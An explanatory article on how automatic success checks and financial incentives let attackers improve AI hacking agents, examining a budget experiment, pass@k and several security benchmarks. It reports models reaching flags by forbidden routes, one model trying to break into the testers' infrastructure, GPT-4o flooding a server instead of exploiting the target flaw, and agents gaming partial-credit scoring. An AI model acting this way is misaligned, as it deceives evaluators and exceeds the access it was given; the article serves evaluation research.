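# How automatic success checks and financial rewards let AI hacking agents improve, and what this means for access to models

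## What does it mean for a hacking agent to improve without outside help?

A hacking agent is a language model that attacks software on its own. It runs a command, reads the output, picks the next command, and repeats this until it succeeds or its budget runs out. Defenders use such agents to find flaws early, and criminals can use them to break into systems. AI developers and government institutes therefore test new models for hacking skill before release, often by counting how many security puzzles the models solve.

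Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argued that most such tests miss part of the danger because an attacker can run an agent repeatedly, alter it and keep the changes that help. In hacking, it is unusually easy to see which changes helped, and successful attacks can fund further attempts. In their experiments, less than $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on beginners' puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point. If the argument is right, it matters a good deal who can use capable models and who can retrain them.

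### One puzzle from start to finish

The puzzles are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. Each one hides a secret string, the flag, that a player can reach only by solving a security problem, so producing the flag proves that the player solved it. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, into a test for language models. Each task has an instruction, some files and the hidden flag, and runs in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that the tester can wipe and restart.

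In one of these tasks, which Wei and colleagues give as an example, the agent gets a single file and a one-line instruction to decrypt it to find the flag. The file contained a few dozen characters of gibberish. The agent guessed that this was a rotation cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and wrote a script to try different shifts. A shift of 18 gave the words "rotation decrypted", with digits in place of some letters. The agent submitted this string, but the checker rejected it. The agent then tried a more elaborate cipher, hit an error, and went back to the rotation. On its 16th tool call, it submitted the same string with three letters capitalised, and the checker accepted it.

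That small episode illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The model is the trained network that produced the text. The scaffold around it consists of the tool that runs commands, the tool that submits flags, the standing instructions, and the record of earlier steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as the fixed code of an agent, everything apart from the model's trained parameters. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The checker is a verifier, an automatic test of success, which here only compares two strings. The reward is 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else, including a flag with three letters in the wrong case. Researchers still use this arrangement. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes an agent with the same two tools on the same collection of puzzles,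 which can try again or give up after a wrong flag.

Unlike the cipher puzzle, many harder puzzles give the player a flawed program and require them to write an exploit. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as read a protected file. If the flag is in that file, retrieving it proves that the exploit works.

Wei and colleagues chose this run to show an agent benefiting from advice the model had written for itself after an earlier failure. A single transcript is weak evidence of this. The advice was mostly about guessing likely keys, but a plain rotation opened the file.

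### Spending during the attack, and before it

An attacker can use computing power during the attack itself. Wei and colleagues call this deployment-time compute. Their agent works in two nested loops. In the inner loop, it issues commands for up to a set number of rounds. In the outer loop, it wipes its memory and restarts the task, up to *k* times. An attacker can raise either limit, or let the model revise its own instructions between attempts.

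The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, testers run the agent *n* times on a task, count the *c* successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so that the fraction is the chance of drawing nothing but failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 12. Its pass@1 is 25%, and its pass@4 is about 75%. The agent is exactly as good in the second case as in the first. The attacker has bought more lottery tickets, and the verifier picks out the winner. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, saw this on the InterCode puzzles, where ten attempts instead of one took OpenAI's GPT-4 from 47% to 62%.

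An attacker uses adaptation-time compute, by contrast, to change the agent on practice tasks before the attack. The attacker can train the model on its own successful attempts, or have it propose new workflows for the scaffold and keep whichever scores best. This tends to take more compute at the start, but the gain can carry over to new tasks.

How much this helps depends on the target. If attackers can copy a program onto their own machine, they can attack it repeatedly from the same starting point. Wei and colleagues call such a target non-stateful, meaning that it can be reset. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords is stateful. They assume the attacker gets only one attempt at a stateful target, so any practice has to happen beforehand.

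Changing the model itself means training it further. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a narrower set of examples, which adjusts its parameters towards that kind of work. Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model makes attempts, something such as a flag checker scores them, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Attackers who modify a model at this stage are therefore working on a part of the process that now gives developers much of their progress.

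What attackers can change depends on their access to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anybody can download and then modify without restriction. Users can do this without anyone else knowing. A hosted model stays on its developer's machines, so the developer can monitor users' requests and refuse them. Users can still build their own scaffold and make repeated attempts, as far as the developer allows, but they can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service.

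Both kinds of spending have been studied outside hacking. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. *V-STaR* (2024) labels each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and only those labelled 1 go into the next round of training. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied repeated sampling and found that one model's success at repairing real software faults rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. In areas with no automatic verifier, the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

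### The argument in steps

Wei and colleagues do not number their premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. An attacker can check automatically whether an attempt at hacking succeeded.
2. Successful hacking pays.
3. Given 1, attackers can measure whether a change made their agent better, and can find the one attempt that worked among many that did not.
4. Given 2, they can afford to keep making changes and attempts.
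5. So the agent that attacks may well be better than the agent that somebody tested.
6. So a test of the released model alone understates the risk.

The authors support the first premise by pointing out that successful intruders usually know they have succeeded, because they have gained access or data. They support the second by citing ransomware, which they put at over a billion dollars a year, and the bounties that companies pay to people who report flaws.

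The weak spot in the argument, if there is one, is between 3 and 5, because measuring progress does not produce it. If an agent fails at every attempt, the verifier returns only zeros, which leaves nothing to select or train on. The self-training in the study began from 33 successful attempts that the unmodified agent had already made. So the argument applies to improving a skill that a model already shows at least occasionally, and much less to a model that lacks the skill.

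Step 6 depends on how testers run their evaluations. Of the seven earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues compared, several already allowed repeated attempts, up to 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American government institutes let OpenAI's o1 run for up to 100 rounds. None let the agent refine its own instructions, train on its successes or rebuild its workflow. The criticism that testers evaluate the model "as released" is therefore fairer about changes to the agent than about repetition. Wei and colleagues want testers, at a minimum, to increase attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

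The security researcher Sean Heelan reached much the same conclusion in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes experiments from early 2026 in which agents wrote working exploits for a previously unknown flaw. Heelan expects attackers to be limited by the number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) they can pay for, rather than the number of hackers they employ, if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to search for a solution unaided, which takes some baseline ability in the model, and it must have a fast, accurate verifier that needs no human involvement. Profit is not a condition, but money did limit the experiments, since Heelan's budget for the harder tasks ran out before the models reached their limit.

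### What counts as outside help

In the study, "without any external assistance" means that the agent gets no advice from a security expert, no help from a stronger model, and no solutions or hints from elsewhere. It can use only its own model, a fixed amount of computing, and feedback from the environment. Zelikman and colleagues' original recipe has a step in which the model, after failing a question, sees the right answer and writes a justification for it. Wei and colleagues cut that step because the answer comes from outside. When they had a model redesign the agent's workflow, they used the same model that ran inside the agent.

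Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% on InterCode by reading the logs of failed runs, installing missing tools that the agent had tried to use, and bringing in a more powerful model to do the planning. Real attackers can do all of that too, but nearly all of it counts as outside help by Wei and colleagues' standard.

The rule against outside help is mainly meant to show what caused an improvement, even though criminals won't follow it. If an expert coaches an agent and the agent improves, it is hard to say how much of the danger came from the model and how much from the expert. That distinction matters for estimates of marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. It also matters in American liability law, where causation is part of the case and courts may expect a developer to have considered foreseeable modifications. The fixed computing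 budget has a legal motive too, because California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have put models fine-tuned within a set amount of computing under the same rules as the original. Finally, attackers without expert knowledge can use improvements that don't require it.

The restriction is on information, and skilled people were still involved. The researchers set up the verifier and wrote the instructions under which the model revised its own prompts. They also had 54 practice puzzles with known flags, from the same competition as the 36 test puzzles. An attacker with a real target has to make the practice material first. Wei and colleagues suggest the attacker could study the target and build a copy of its behaviour, which sounds like work for somebody competent. So the measured gain probably understates the gain for a capable criminal group, which can use any help it likes, and may overstate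 it for a novice facing an unfamiliar system.

### Where feedback is slow

Hacking attempts can be checked faster than many other kinds of work. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone could propose but which would take years to test. An agent that invented diets could produce thousands in an afternoon, then wait years for its first score. Checking every claim in an essay can also take longer than writing it.

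Jason Wei proposed a "law", more a rule of thumb, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. It depends on five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank better answers above worse ones. A CTF meets the first four. It fails the last because a flag is either right or wrong, but averaging results over many puzzles gives a score that can rise gradually.

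The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a shorter list, quoted in Willison (2025), with a requirement that Jason Wei's omits: the environment must be resettable, so that the agent can start over after a failed attempt. A puzzle in a container or a program on the attacker's own machine meets this requirement, but somebody else's live network does not. Heelan points out that one wrong action in a live network can alert the defenders, who then throw the agent out and end its search. He thought the exploit experiments were less informative about such tasks.

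## When can success at hacking be checked automatically, and when not?

Wei and colleagues state their first premise in a weaker and a stronger form. They first write that it is usually clear when an attack has worked. Later, to explain why repeated attempts help, they write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". The weaker claim is hard to dispute, but only some of the checks that researchers use are perfect. This matters because an agent that learns from a faulty check also learns from the check's errors.

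### How a wrong check misleads

A verifier can pass an attempt that failed (a false positive) or fail one that succeeded (a false negative). These errors shift the mark a little in an ordinary exam, but they compound in training, because false positives reinforce methods that don't work and false negatives discourage methods that do. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score by exploiting the check instead of getting better at the task.

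Attackers who never train the model, and just run it many times and keep whatever passes, have a related problem. Suppose each attempt really succeeds with probability *p*, and the check wrongly passes a fraction *f* of the failures but never misses a success. Then the share of passes that are real is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose the check wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts (*f* = 1%). If the agent succeeds half the time, 99% of the passes are real, but if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, only about half are. Running the agent more often doesn't raise that share, because real and false passes accumulate in the same proportion. So a check can work well for easy tasks and be nearly useless for hard ones, where an attacker would want to buy more attempts.

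### Flags

A matching flag comes closest to a perfect check, because a correct flag is very hard to produce by luck. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test records for signs of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task, and no guess worked.

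A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which the older o3 did the same. Agents also found a flag that had accidentally ended up in a configuration file they could read.

In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to reach flags by forbidden routes, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking a machine that wasn't the target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI believes that no successful cheating got into its published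 results, but it bases this on people reading the transcripts. A program can check whether a submitted flag matches the correct one, but people still have to confirm that the match means what the tester thinks it means.

In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no solution existed. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring also detected data leaving a testing system during evaluations with open internet access.

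Much of this is a bigger problem for testers than for attackers. An attacker mainly wants to know whether the agent got in, so many of the tester's false positives are successes for the attacker. For example, a password left in a configuration file spoils a test, but an attacker can use it to break in. The exception is a shortcut that exists only in the practice environment, such as a published walkthrough. An agent trained with such shortcuts would learn to look up answers that don't exist for real targets.

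Flags can also produce false negatives. The checker rejected the correctly decrypted cipher because of three lower-case letters. Wei and colleagues also dropped 10 of the 100 InterCode puzzles as unsolvable, which even the best agent would fail. All their experiments used flags, so "perfect" is close to right for their results, but it is much less accurate for real software, where nobody has planted a flag.

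### Crashes

A common substitute is to check whether the program crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Sanitizers, safety checks that a compiler builds into a program, halt the program with an error report when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues take a pass to mean that the input "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses".

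A sanitizer crash is good evidence of a real defect, but it falls short of an attack, because making a program stop is easier than making it do what the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that testing exploitation would need finer-grained checks, and Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes a separate benchmark for that step, led from UC Berkeley. Checking for crashes also detects only some kinds of flaw. A program with a logic error or weak cryptography can give away its secrets while running normally.

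The Chinese company Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models partly on reproducing known flaws. Its October report on them, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), raised a more basic objection, that CyberGym's check was unfit to serve as a reward. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and fails. If the repaired version contains unrelated changes, an input that triggers some other bug may crash only the old version and pass. This second error is a serious risk in large C and C++ programs, which have dozens of reachable ways to crash. Xiaomi wrote that either error "corrupts the training gradient," the direction in which training adjusts the model. It also ruled out using a language model as the judge, because the judge gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next.

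Xiaomi was arguing for its own check and gave no figures for how often CyberGym's is wrong. In November, Ding and Wu (2026) published some in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They examined which flaw each input triggered in one full run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed, 89 (about 7%) had triggered a different flaw from the one in the task, and the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Counting only inputs shown to have triggered the right flaw lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Another 149 inputs failed because they crashed both versions, but 20 of them appear to have triggered the right flaw, which would mean the check failed just under 2% of the correct inputs.

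One of the wrong passes involved HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text. The task concerned a bug in reading one type of font table, but the model's input contained no such table. The input crashed the program in another part of the font reader, and it passed because the repaired version also fixed that second bug.

Some of the trouble comes from the tasks themselves. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the original crash report, and 40% of the passes on those tasks hit the wrong flaw. Cleaning up the tasks would not remove the problem, because 3.7% of the passes hit the wrong flaw even where the materials looked consistent. These numbers are provisional, because a language model made many of the judgments about which flaw an input had hit, and nobody has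 independently validated those judgments. The labels on the tasks seem more reliable, since reviewers who rechecked a sample of 90 overturned two.

So Xiaomi was right that both errors occur. They are fairly small when the check is used for testing, but could be worse in training. GLM-5.3 was told to reproduce the flaw in the description, and mostly did. But thousands of rounds of training on the same check could favour whichever passing crash was easiest to reach, so the error rate from one run may not apply to training.

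An attacker looking for any way into a program would also count some results that a benchmark scores as failures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed versions in which the target flaw had supposedly been fixed. The benchmark scored these as failures, but when the researchers investigated them, they found nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete repairs.

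### Access and money

Most of Wei and colleagues' examples of a clear signal involve gaining access. CVE-Bench, a test built on publicly known flaws in server software, works similarly, with a grader that checks the server for a specified effect, such as a new file appearing or the server no longer responding.

An attack's effect shows that something worked, but not which method caused it. CAISI found that several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, had produced the effect without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. GPT-4o flooded a server with data until it stopped responding. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted the server offline, but an attacker trying to train an agent to exploit the flaw would have trained it to flood servers instead. Gaining access also doesn't show how long the access will last or whether the defenders have noticed.

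The amount of money stolen gives a more graded measure of success. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds, so a tester can copy the blockchain, let the agent attack the copy, and check whether the attacker's balance goes up. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collects 541 real incidents and tests agents this way on 200 of them. Each exploit's score is its profit divided by the original thief's, capped at 1, so an agent that steals half as much as the thief scores 0.5.

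Partial credit also caused a problem. An earlier version of the scoring gave an exploit 0.3 points just for compiling, meaning that the computer could translate the code into runnable form. Agents collected these points by submitting empty contracts, which compile but attack nothing. An agent that learned from this score would have been rewarded for empty contracts but not for a serious attempt that failed to compile. Huang and colleagues removed the bonus.

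Both kinds of error also occurred in the other tasks. When agents had to name a flaw, the scoring at first gave zero to correct answers that used a different term from the answer key. When agents had to repair a contract, some made the vulnerable function refuse every request, which blocked legitimate users as well as attackers. In the final results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but produced a working repair in only 1.1% of cases. It would have ranked first at repair if the benchmark had counted only blocked attacks.

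A rise in a simulated balance proves that the attack works against a copy of the contract in a particular past state, but not that it would work today, with other people trading at the same time. Nearly all of the CyberChainBench cases fit into a single transaction, so the benchmark mostly leaves out slower attacks that take several steps.

### Copies and live systems

All of these checks ran on targets that the testers could restore. Wei and colleagues count both copied software and stolen password hashes as resettable. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can test guesses against it offline. A website that blocks the sender's internet address after a suspicious database query is stateful, like the login page that locks accounts. Defenders may also respond to repeated failed logins by recording more activity.

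Which group a target belongs to depends on how it reacts, not on the technique alone. Wei and colleagues put password guessing in both groups. In one, malware tries passwords against network services and can supposedly start afresh each time. In the other, password guessing triggers lockouts. If the target counts failures, each failed guess changes the conditions for the next one.

Having few attempts makes an attack harder, and it makes learning harder still. Suppose an attacker changes an agent and wants to know whether its success rate has risen from 20% to 30%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), this takes about 290 attempts with each version. With puzzles in containers, those attempts require only computing time. Against one company's live network, the test is impractical because the company would notice long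 before the attacker had an answer.

Results from live systems are also noisier. If a program in a container stops responding right after the agent's input, the input almost certainly caused it. If a live server stops responding, the agent may have crashed it, a firewall may have blocked the agent, or somebody may have taken the server down for maintenance. Similarly, a rejected password may be wrong, or it may be the right password for an account that the agent's earlier guesses have locked, in which case the agent has caused a false negative. Real improvement is also hard to recognise, because the target changes between attempts.

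Agents therefore have to practice on a copy of the target, and the practice is more useful the more closely the copy resembles the original. A copy of open-source software can be nearly exact, but an attacker copying a company's internal network has to guess at much of the layout, so an agent that does well on the copy can still fail on the real network.

Blockchains are unusual among live targets because they are easy to copy. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the same transactions from the same starting state always give the same result, and that anybody can set up an isolated copy of a real deployment. An attacker can rehearse on the copy as often as the budget allows without touching the original, and hardly any other live target allows so much practice. The real chain keeps changing in the meantime, so a rehearsed attack can stop working.

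### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An exploit that drains an account has clearly worked. But when an agent only reports that a function is dangerous, somebody has to check the claim, either by attacking the function or by comparing the report with a list of known flaws.

Crashes partly get round this. Wang and colleagues also let agents search 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which showed the researchers where flaws might be, but they had to sort through them by hand to confirm 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws.

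EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests finding flaws and exploiting them separately, with repair as a third task. The flaws it uses come from 40 security audits of smart contracts, mostly open competitions that offer auditors prizes for finding flaws. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), an agent in detect mode audits the code and gets credit for each listed flaw it finds, with a language model matching its findings to the list. In patch mode, the agent edits the contract, and automated tests check that the contract still works and the attack no longer works. In exploit mode, the agent attacks contracts on a private blockchain, and a program replays its transactions to check whether the money moved.

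The launch results covered 120 flaws for detection, 45 for patching and 24 for exploiting, according to *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a post by the security firm Cantina. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at detection, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best at patching and exploiting. Writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) recalled that the top models had exploited less than 20% of the critical flaws when the project began. OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws instead of 120 and a score of 71.0% for exploiting, with no explanation of the change.

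The table gives the best score by any agent in each test. Peng and colleagues did not test patching.

| Test | Finding | Patching | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at launch, February 2026 | 45.6% | 41.5% | 72.2% |
| EVMbench tasks, rerun by Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 47.5% | – | 61.1% |
| 22 recent thefts, Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 65.0% | – | 0% |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 37.5% | 23.4% | 43.7% |

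The launch scores don't show that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one, because the percentages refer to different sets of flaws. The exploit set has only 24, so a single flaw moves the score by about four points. When Peng and colleagues reran those tasks with the same grading, GPT-5.3-Codex reached 49.7% at best, more than 20 points below its launch score. The agents' behavior varies between runs even though the grading doesn't, and most settings in the rerun got a single trial. Whether agents score higher at patching or exploiting also varies between benchmarks. In *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's coding agent repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited only 32.5%.

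Peng and colleagues recount better evidence from an experiment in EVMbench itself. With hints from people about the flaw, one agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7%, so much of the difficulty on those tasks was in knowing where to attack.

Peng and colleagues dispute that this holds outside the benchmark. They collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, too late to appear in any of the models' training data. Five agents tried to reproduce each theft on a copy of the blockchain. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents where its report received a grade. These attempts don't test exploitation alone, however, because the agents got no hints and had to both find and exploit each flaw within six hours.

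Huang and colleagues separated the two steps by giving each agent the type of flaw and the function that contained it. Their models, which were newer than those Peng and colleagues used, captured up to 43.7% of the original profit on average. Memorization may explain some of this success, since people had written about many of the incidents online. On incidents from 2025 onwards, Claude Opus 4.7's exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues treat those incidents as too recent for any of their models to have seen, but they also tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data runs to May 2025 according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts.

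OpenZeppelin mainly criticized the EVMbench answer key. Its researchers reviewed only the most recent entries and found at least four listed as high-severity flaws that could not be exploited. According to one entry, a trader can cancel the same order twice and get two refunds, but the contract rejects the second cancellation. In detect mode, an agent gains a point for repeating the auditors' mistake and loses one for correctly finding no problem. Requiring an exploit that moves money would expose the mistake immediately.

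GPT-5, EVMbench's judge, seems to compare reports with the answer key accurately. Peng and colleagues gave it 120 altered but still correct findings, and it accepted all of them. It also accepted three of 120 incorrect findings, and four of 120 when the report began with a false statement that its findings matched the key. The larger weakness is that the key covers only flaws that human auditors reported. If an agent finds something else, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is a new discovery or a false alarm. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent trained on it would benefit from reporting anything remotely suspicious. An attacker would then have to test each report to find the real flaws, which requires an agent that can already write the exploits.

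## How much did a small budget buy in the main experiment?

Wei and colleagues used flags to grade a hacking agent and measured how much an attacker could improve it on a small, fixed budget. The budget was eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, and cost just under $36 at Amazon's rental prices. It had to cover all the work on 36 test puzzles, or about a dollar a puzzle.

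The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming. The scaffold came from researchers at New York University (NYU), but Wei and colleagues removed the tool that let the agent give up. The agent normally had 20 rounds per attempt, where a round is one reply from the model plus the output of any command in it.

The puzzles came from InterCode, Cybench and NYU CTF, which has 200 puzzles from the university's annual competition. Wei and colleagues dropped ten InterCode puzzles because seven needed servers that had shut down, two required the agent to look at pictures, and one lacked a file. They split the remaining InterCode puzzles into the 54 practice and 36 test puzzles so that each group had a similar mix of easy and hard ones. They judged difficulty by how often the unmodified agent solved a puzzle.

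The agent solved few of the puzzles in the two harder collections. In a single attempt, it solved an average of 6.5 of the 200 NYU puzzles and 2.6 of the 40 in Cybench. Wei and colleagues tried more and longer attempts on these collections, but ran their other experiments, including the budget comparison, only on InterCode.

### Working out pass@k

The pass@k formula that Wei and colleagues use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For the agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 12, there are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to pick four runs, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain only failures. So

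pass@4 = 1 − 126/495 ≈ 0.75.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed failure rate underestimates it on average. For example, if 75% of runs fail, this shortcut puts the chance of four failures in a row at 0.75⁴ ≈ 32%, and so pass@4 at 68%. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each puzzle and take the mean.

Rare successes raise pass@*k* a lot when *k* is large. Wei and colleagues normally ran each puzzle 12 times, and with 12 runs, a puzzle that the agent solved only once gets a pass@10 of 0.83.

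The measure also depends on a reliable way to identify the successful attempt, which a flag checker provides. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, that solved 37.7% of their programming problems in one try. With 100 tries per problem, it solved 77.5% when tests chose the answer, but only 44.5% when the researchers took the answer the model rated most probable.

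### What the five changes did

Wei and colleagues changed five things about the agent or how they ran it. The table gives the average number of test puzzles solved, which is 36 minus the failures they counted. They measured the unmodified agent in two sets of runs and got slightly different results.

| Change | Attempts | Solved out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19.8 and 20.9 |
| Longer attempts (30 rounds instead of 20) | 1 | 20.9 |
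| Training on its own successes | 1 | 19.2 |
| The same training, twice as long | 1 | 19.4 |
| Revised workflow | 1 | 22.8 |
| More attempts, nothing else changed | 10 | 29.0 |
| Revised instructions between attempts | 10 | 29.3 |

More attempts helped a great deal, but less each time. The second attempt added 3.6 puzzles to the total and the tenth added 0.3. Wei and colleagues describe this with a curve from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which the share of problems solved after *k* attempts is roughly

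exp(a × k^b),

with *a* and *b* both negative. As *k* grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and the share creeps up towards 100%. A curve through the first and tenth attempts here has *a* ≈ −0.54 and *b* ≈ −0.40. It gives 73% at four attempts, where the measured figure was 74%. It also implies about 87% after 33 attempts, which is as many as the $36 would buy, and some 360 attempts to reach 95%. Even that may be optimistic, because the curve assumes that the agent would solve every puzzle eventually.

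The benefit of longer attempts levelled off sooner. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased the average from 17.3 puzzles solved to 20.9, but going beyond 40 rounds brought no further gain. With more rounds, fewer attempts failed for lack of time, but more failed because the conversation became too long for the model or because the model's replies no longer followed the format the scaffold required. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating itself in round 5 and continued until it reached the limit.

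To revise its instructions, the model looked at its latest failure and wrote itself new advice before trying again. Wei and colleagues found that this was the most effective of the five changes, and therefore the riskiest.

Training the agent on its own successes is the most striking part of the study because it used so little data. One pass through the practice puzzles produced 33 successful runs, and the researchers trained the model on those alone. They report that the trained agent beat the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts they plotted, but by their failure counts it solved 19.2 puzzles in a single attempt and the original solved 19.8. The gap is too small to show that training did harm, but it makes the claimed benefit look unreliable.

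Training for twice as long had a clearer drawback. It raised the agent's single-attempt score on the practice puzzles, but with many attempts the agent fell behind on both practice and test puzzles because its attempts had become too alike. The number of puzzles it failed while stuck repeating one response doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8. This loss of variety seems to be a general side effect of further training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which models became more accurate with further training but gave less varied answers, which was reflected in their pass@k scores. An attacker who plans to run an agent 30 times may therefore be better off with one trained for less time.

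In the last change, the model proposed new workflows for the agent, and the researchers scored each on the practice puzzles. This produced the best single-attempt result in the table. Most of the gain came from avoiding clumsy errors. Failures from badly formatted replies fell from 2.9 puzzles to none, while failures from running out of rounds rose from 7.3 to 9.4. Scores varied widely between versions, which Wei and colleagues attribute to having only a single success rate as feedback on each workflow. Luck probably raised the reported score somewhat, because the scores were noisy and they reported the best version found so far.

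### How much of the gain was skill?

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in one attempt. The reported gain of "more than 40%" is relative to that baseline, so the improved agent solved more than 81% of the puzzles (0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81). That is a gain of at least 23 percentage points, or about eight puzzles.

Much of this came from giving the agent more attempts. Ten plain attempts raised the number of puzzles it solved from 20.9 to 29.0, a relative gain of 39%, without any change to the agent. One or two more attempts at about the same pace would have raised the gain above 40%.

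Revising the instructions never led plain repetition by as much as one puzzle out of 36, even though the agent might learn something from each failure. After ten attempts the lead was 0.3 puzzles. Badly formatted replies nearly disappeared under both methods, falling from 2.9 puzzles to 0.2 with revision and from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain repetition, although Wei and colleagues credit the revisions for the drop.

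Accounting for cost makes the ranking even less certain. The $36 pays for 33 plain attempts at the test set but only 15 with revision. If revised attempts followed the same kind of curve as plain ones, 15 of them would solve about 84% of the puzzles, compared with about 87% for 33 plain attempts. Both figures are extrapolated from ten attempts and could easily be wrong by more than the gap between them, but they give little reason to think revision was the better use of the money.

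Revision did better in a later study. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain repetition, using four newer models from Chinese developers on harder tasks: the NYU puzzles, simulated break-ins, and real flaws in web software. Increasing the number of plain attempts from 4 to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points on average. An agent that revised itself between attempts, also with at most 16, solved 13.6 percentage points more than the unrevised agent did with 16. Revision needs extra calls to the model, so the spending was not equal, but the difference is still far larger than the one Wei and colleagues measured.

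For an attacker who needs only one break-in, four attempts with a 25% chance each are nearly as good as one attempt with a 75% chance, provided the failures cost little and nobody notices them. Repetition can also make up for a weaker model. *Large Language Monkeys* found that five attempts with a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek repaired 29.6% of a set of software faults. One attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o repaired 24.0% and cost more than three times as much as the five DeepSeek attempts.

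But extra attempts don't help a model that lacks the necessary skill entirely. In the same study, small models from the Pythia family solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

### When there is only one attempt

Wei and colleagues also compared the changes on pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, because repeated attempts don't help against a target that allows only one. This comparison covered longer attempts, training and a revised workflow.

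The same $36 bought much less. Longer attempts reached their limit of 40 rounds after 2.5 of the eight hours, and spending more on them achieved nothing. Training took 7.1 hours, including 2.8 hours to collect the successful runs and test the result. Each new workflow took about two hours to propose and score, so the budget covered three at most.

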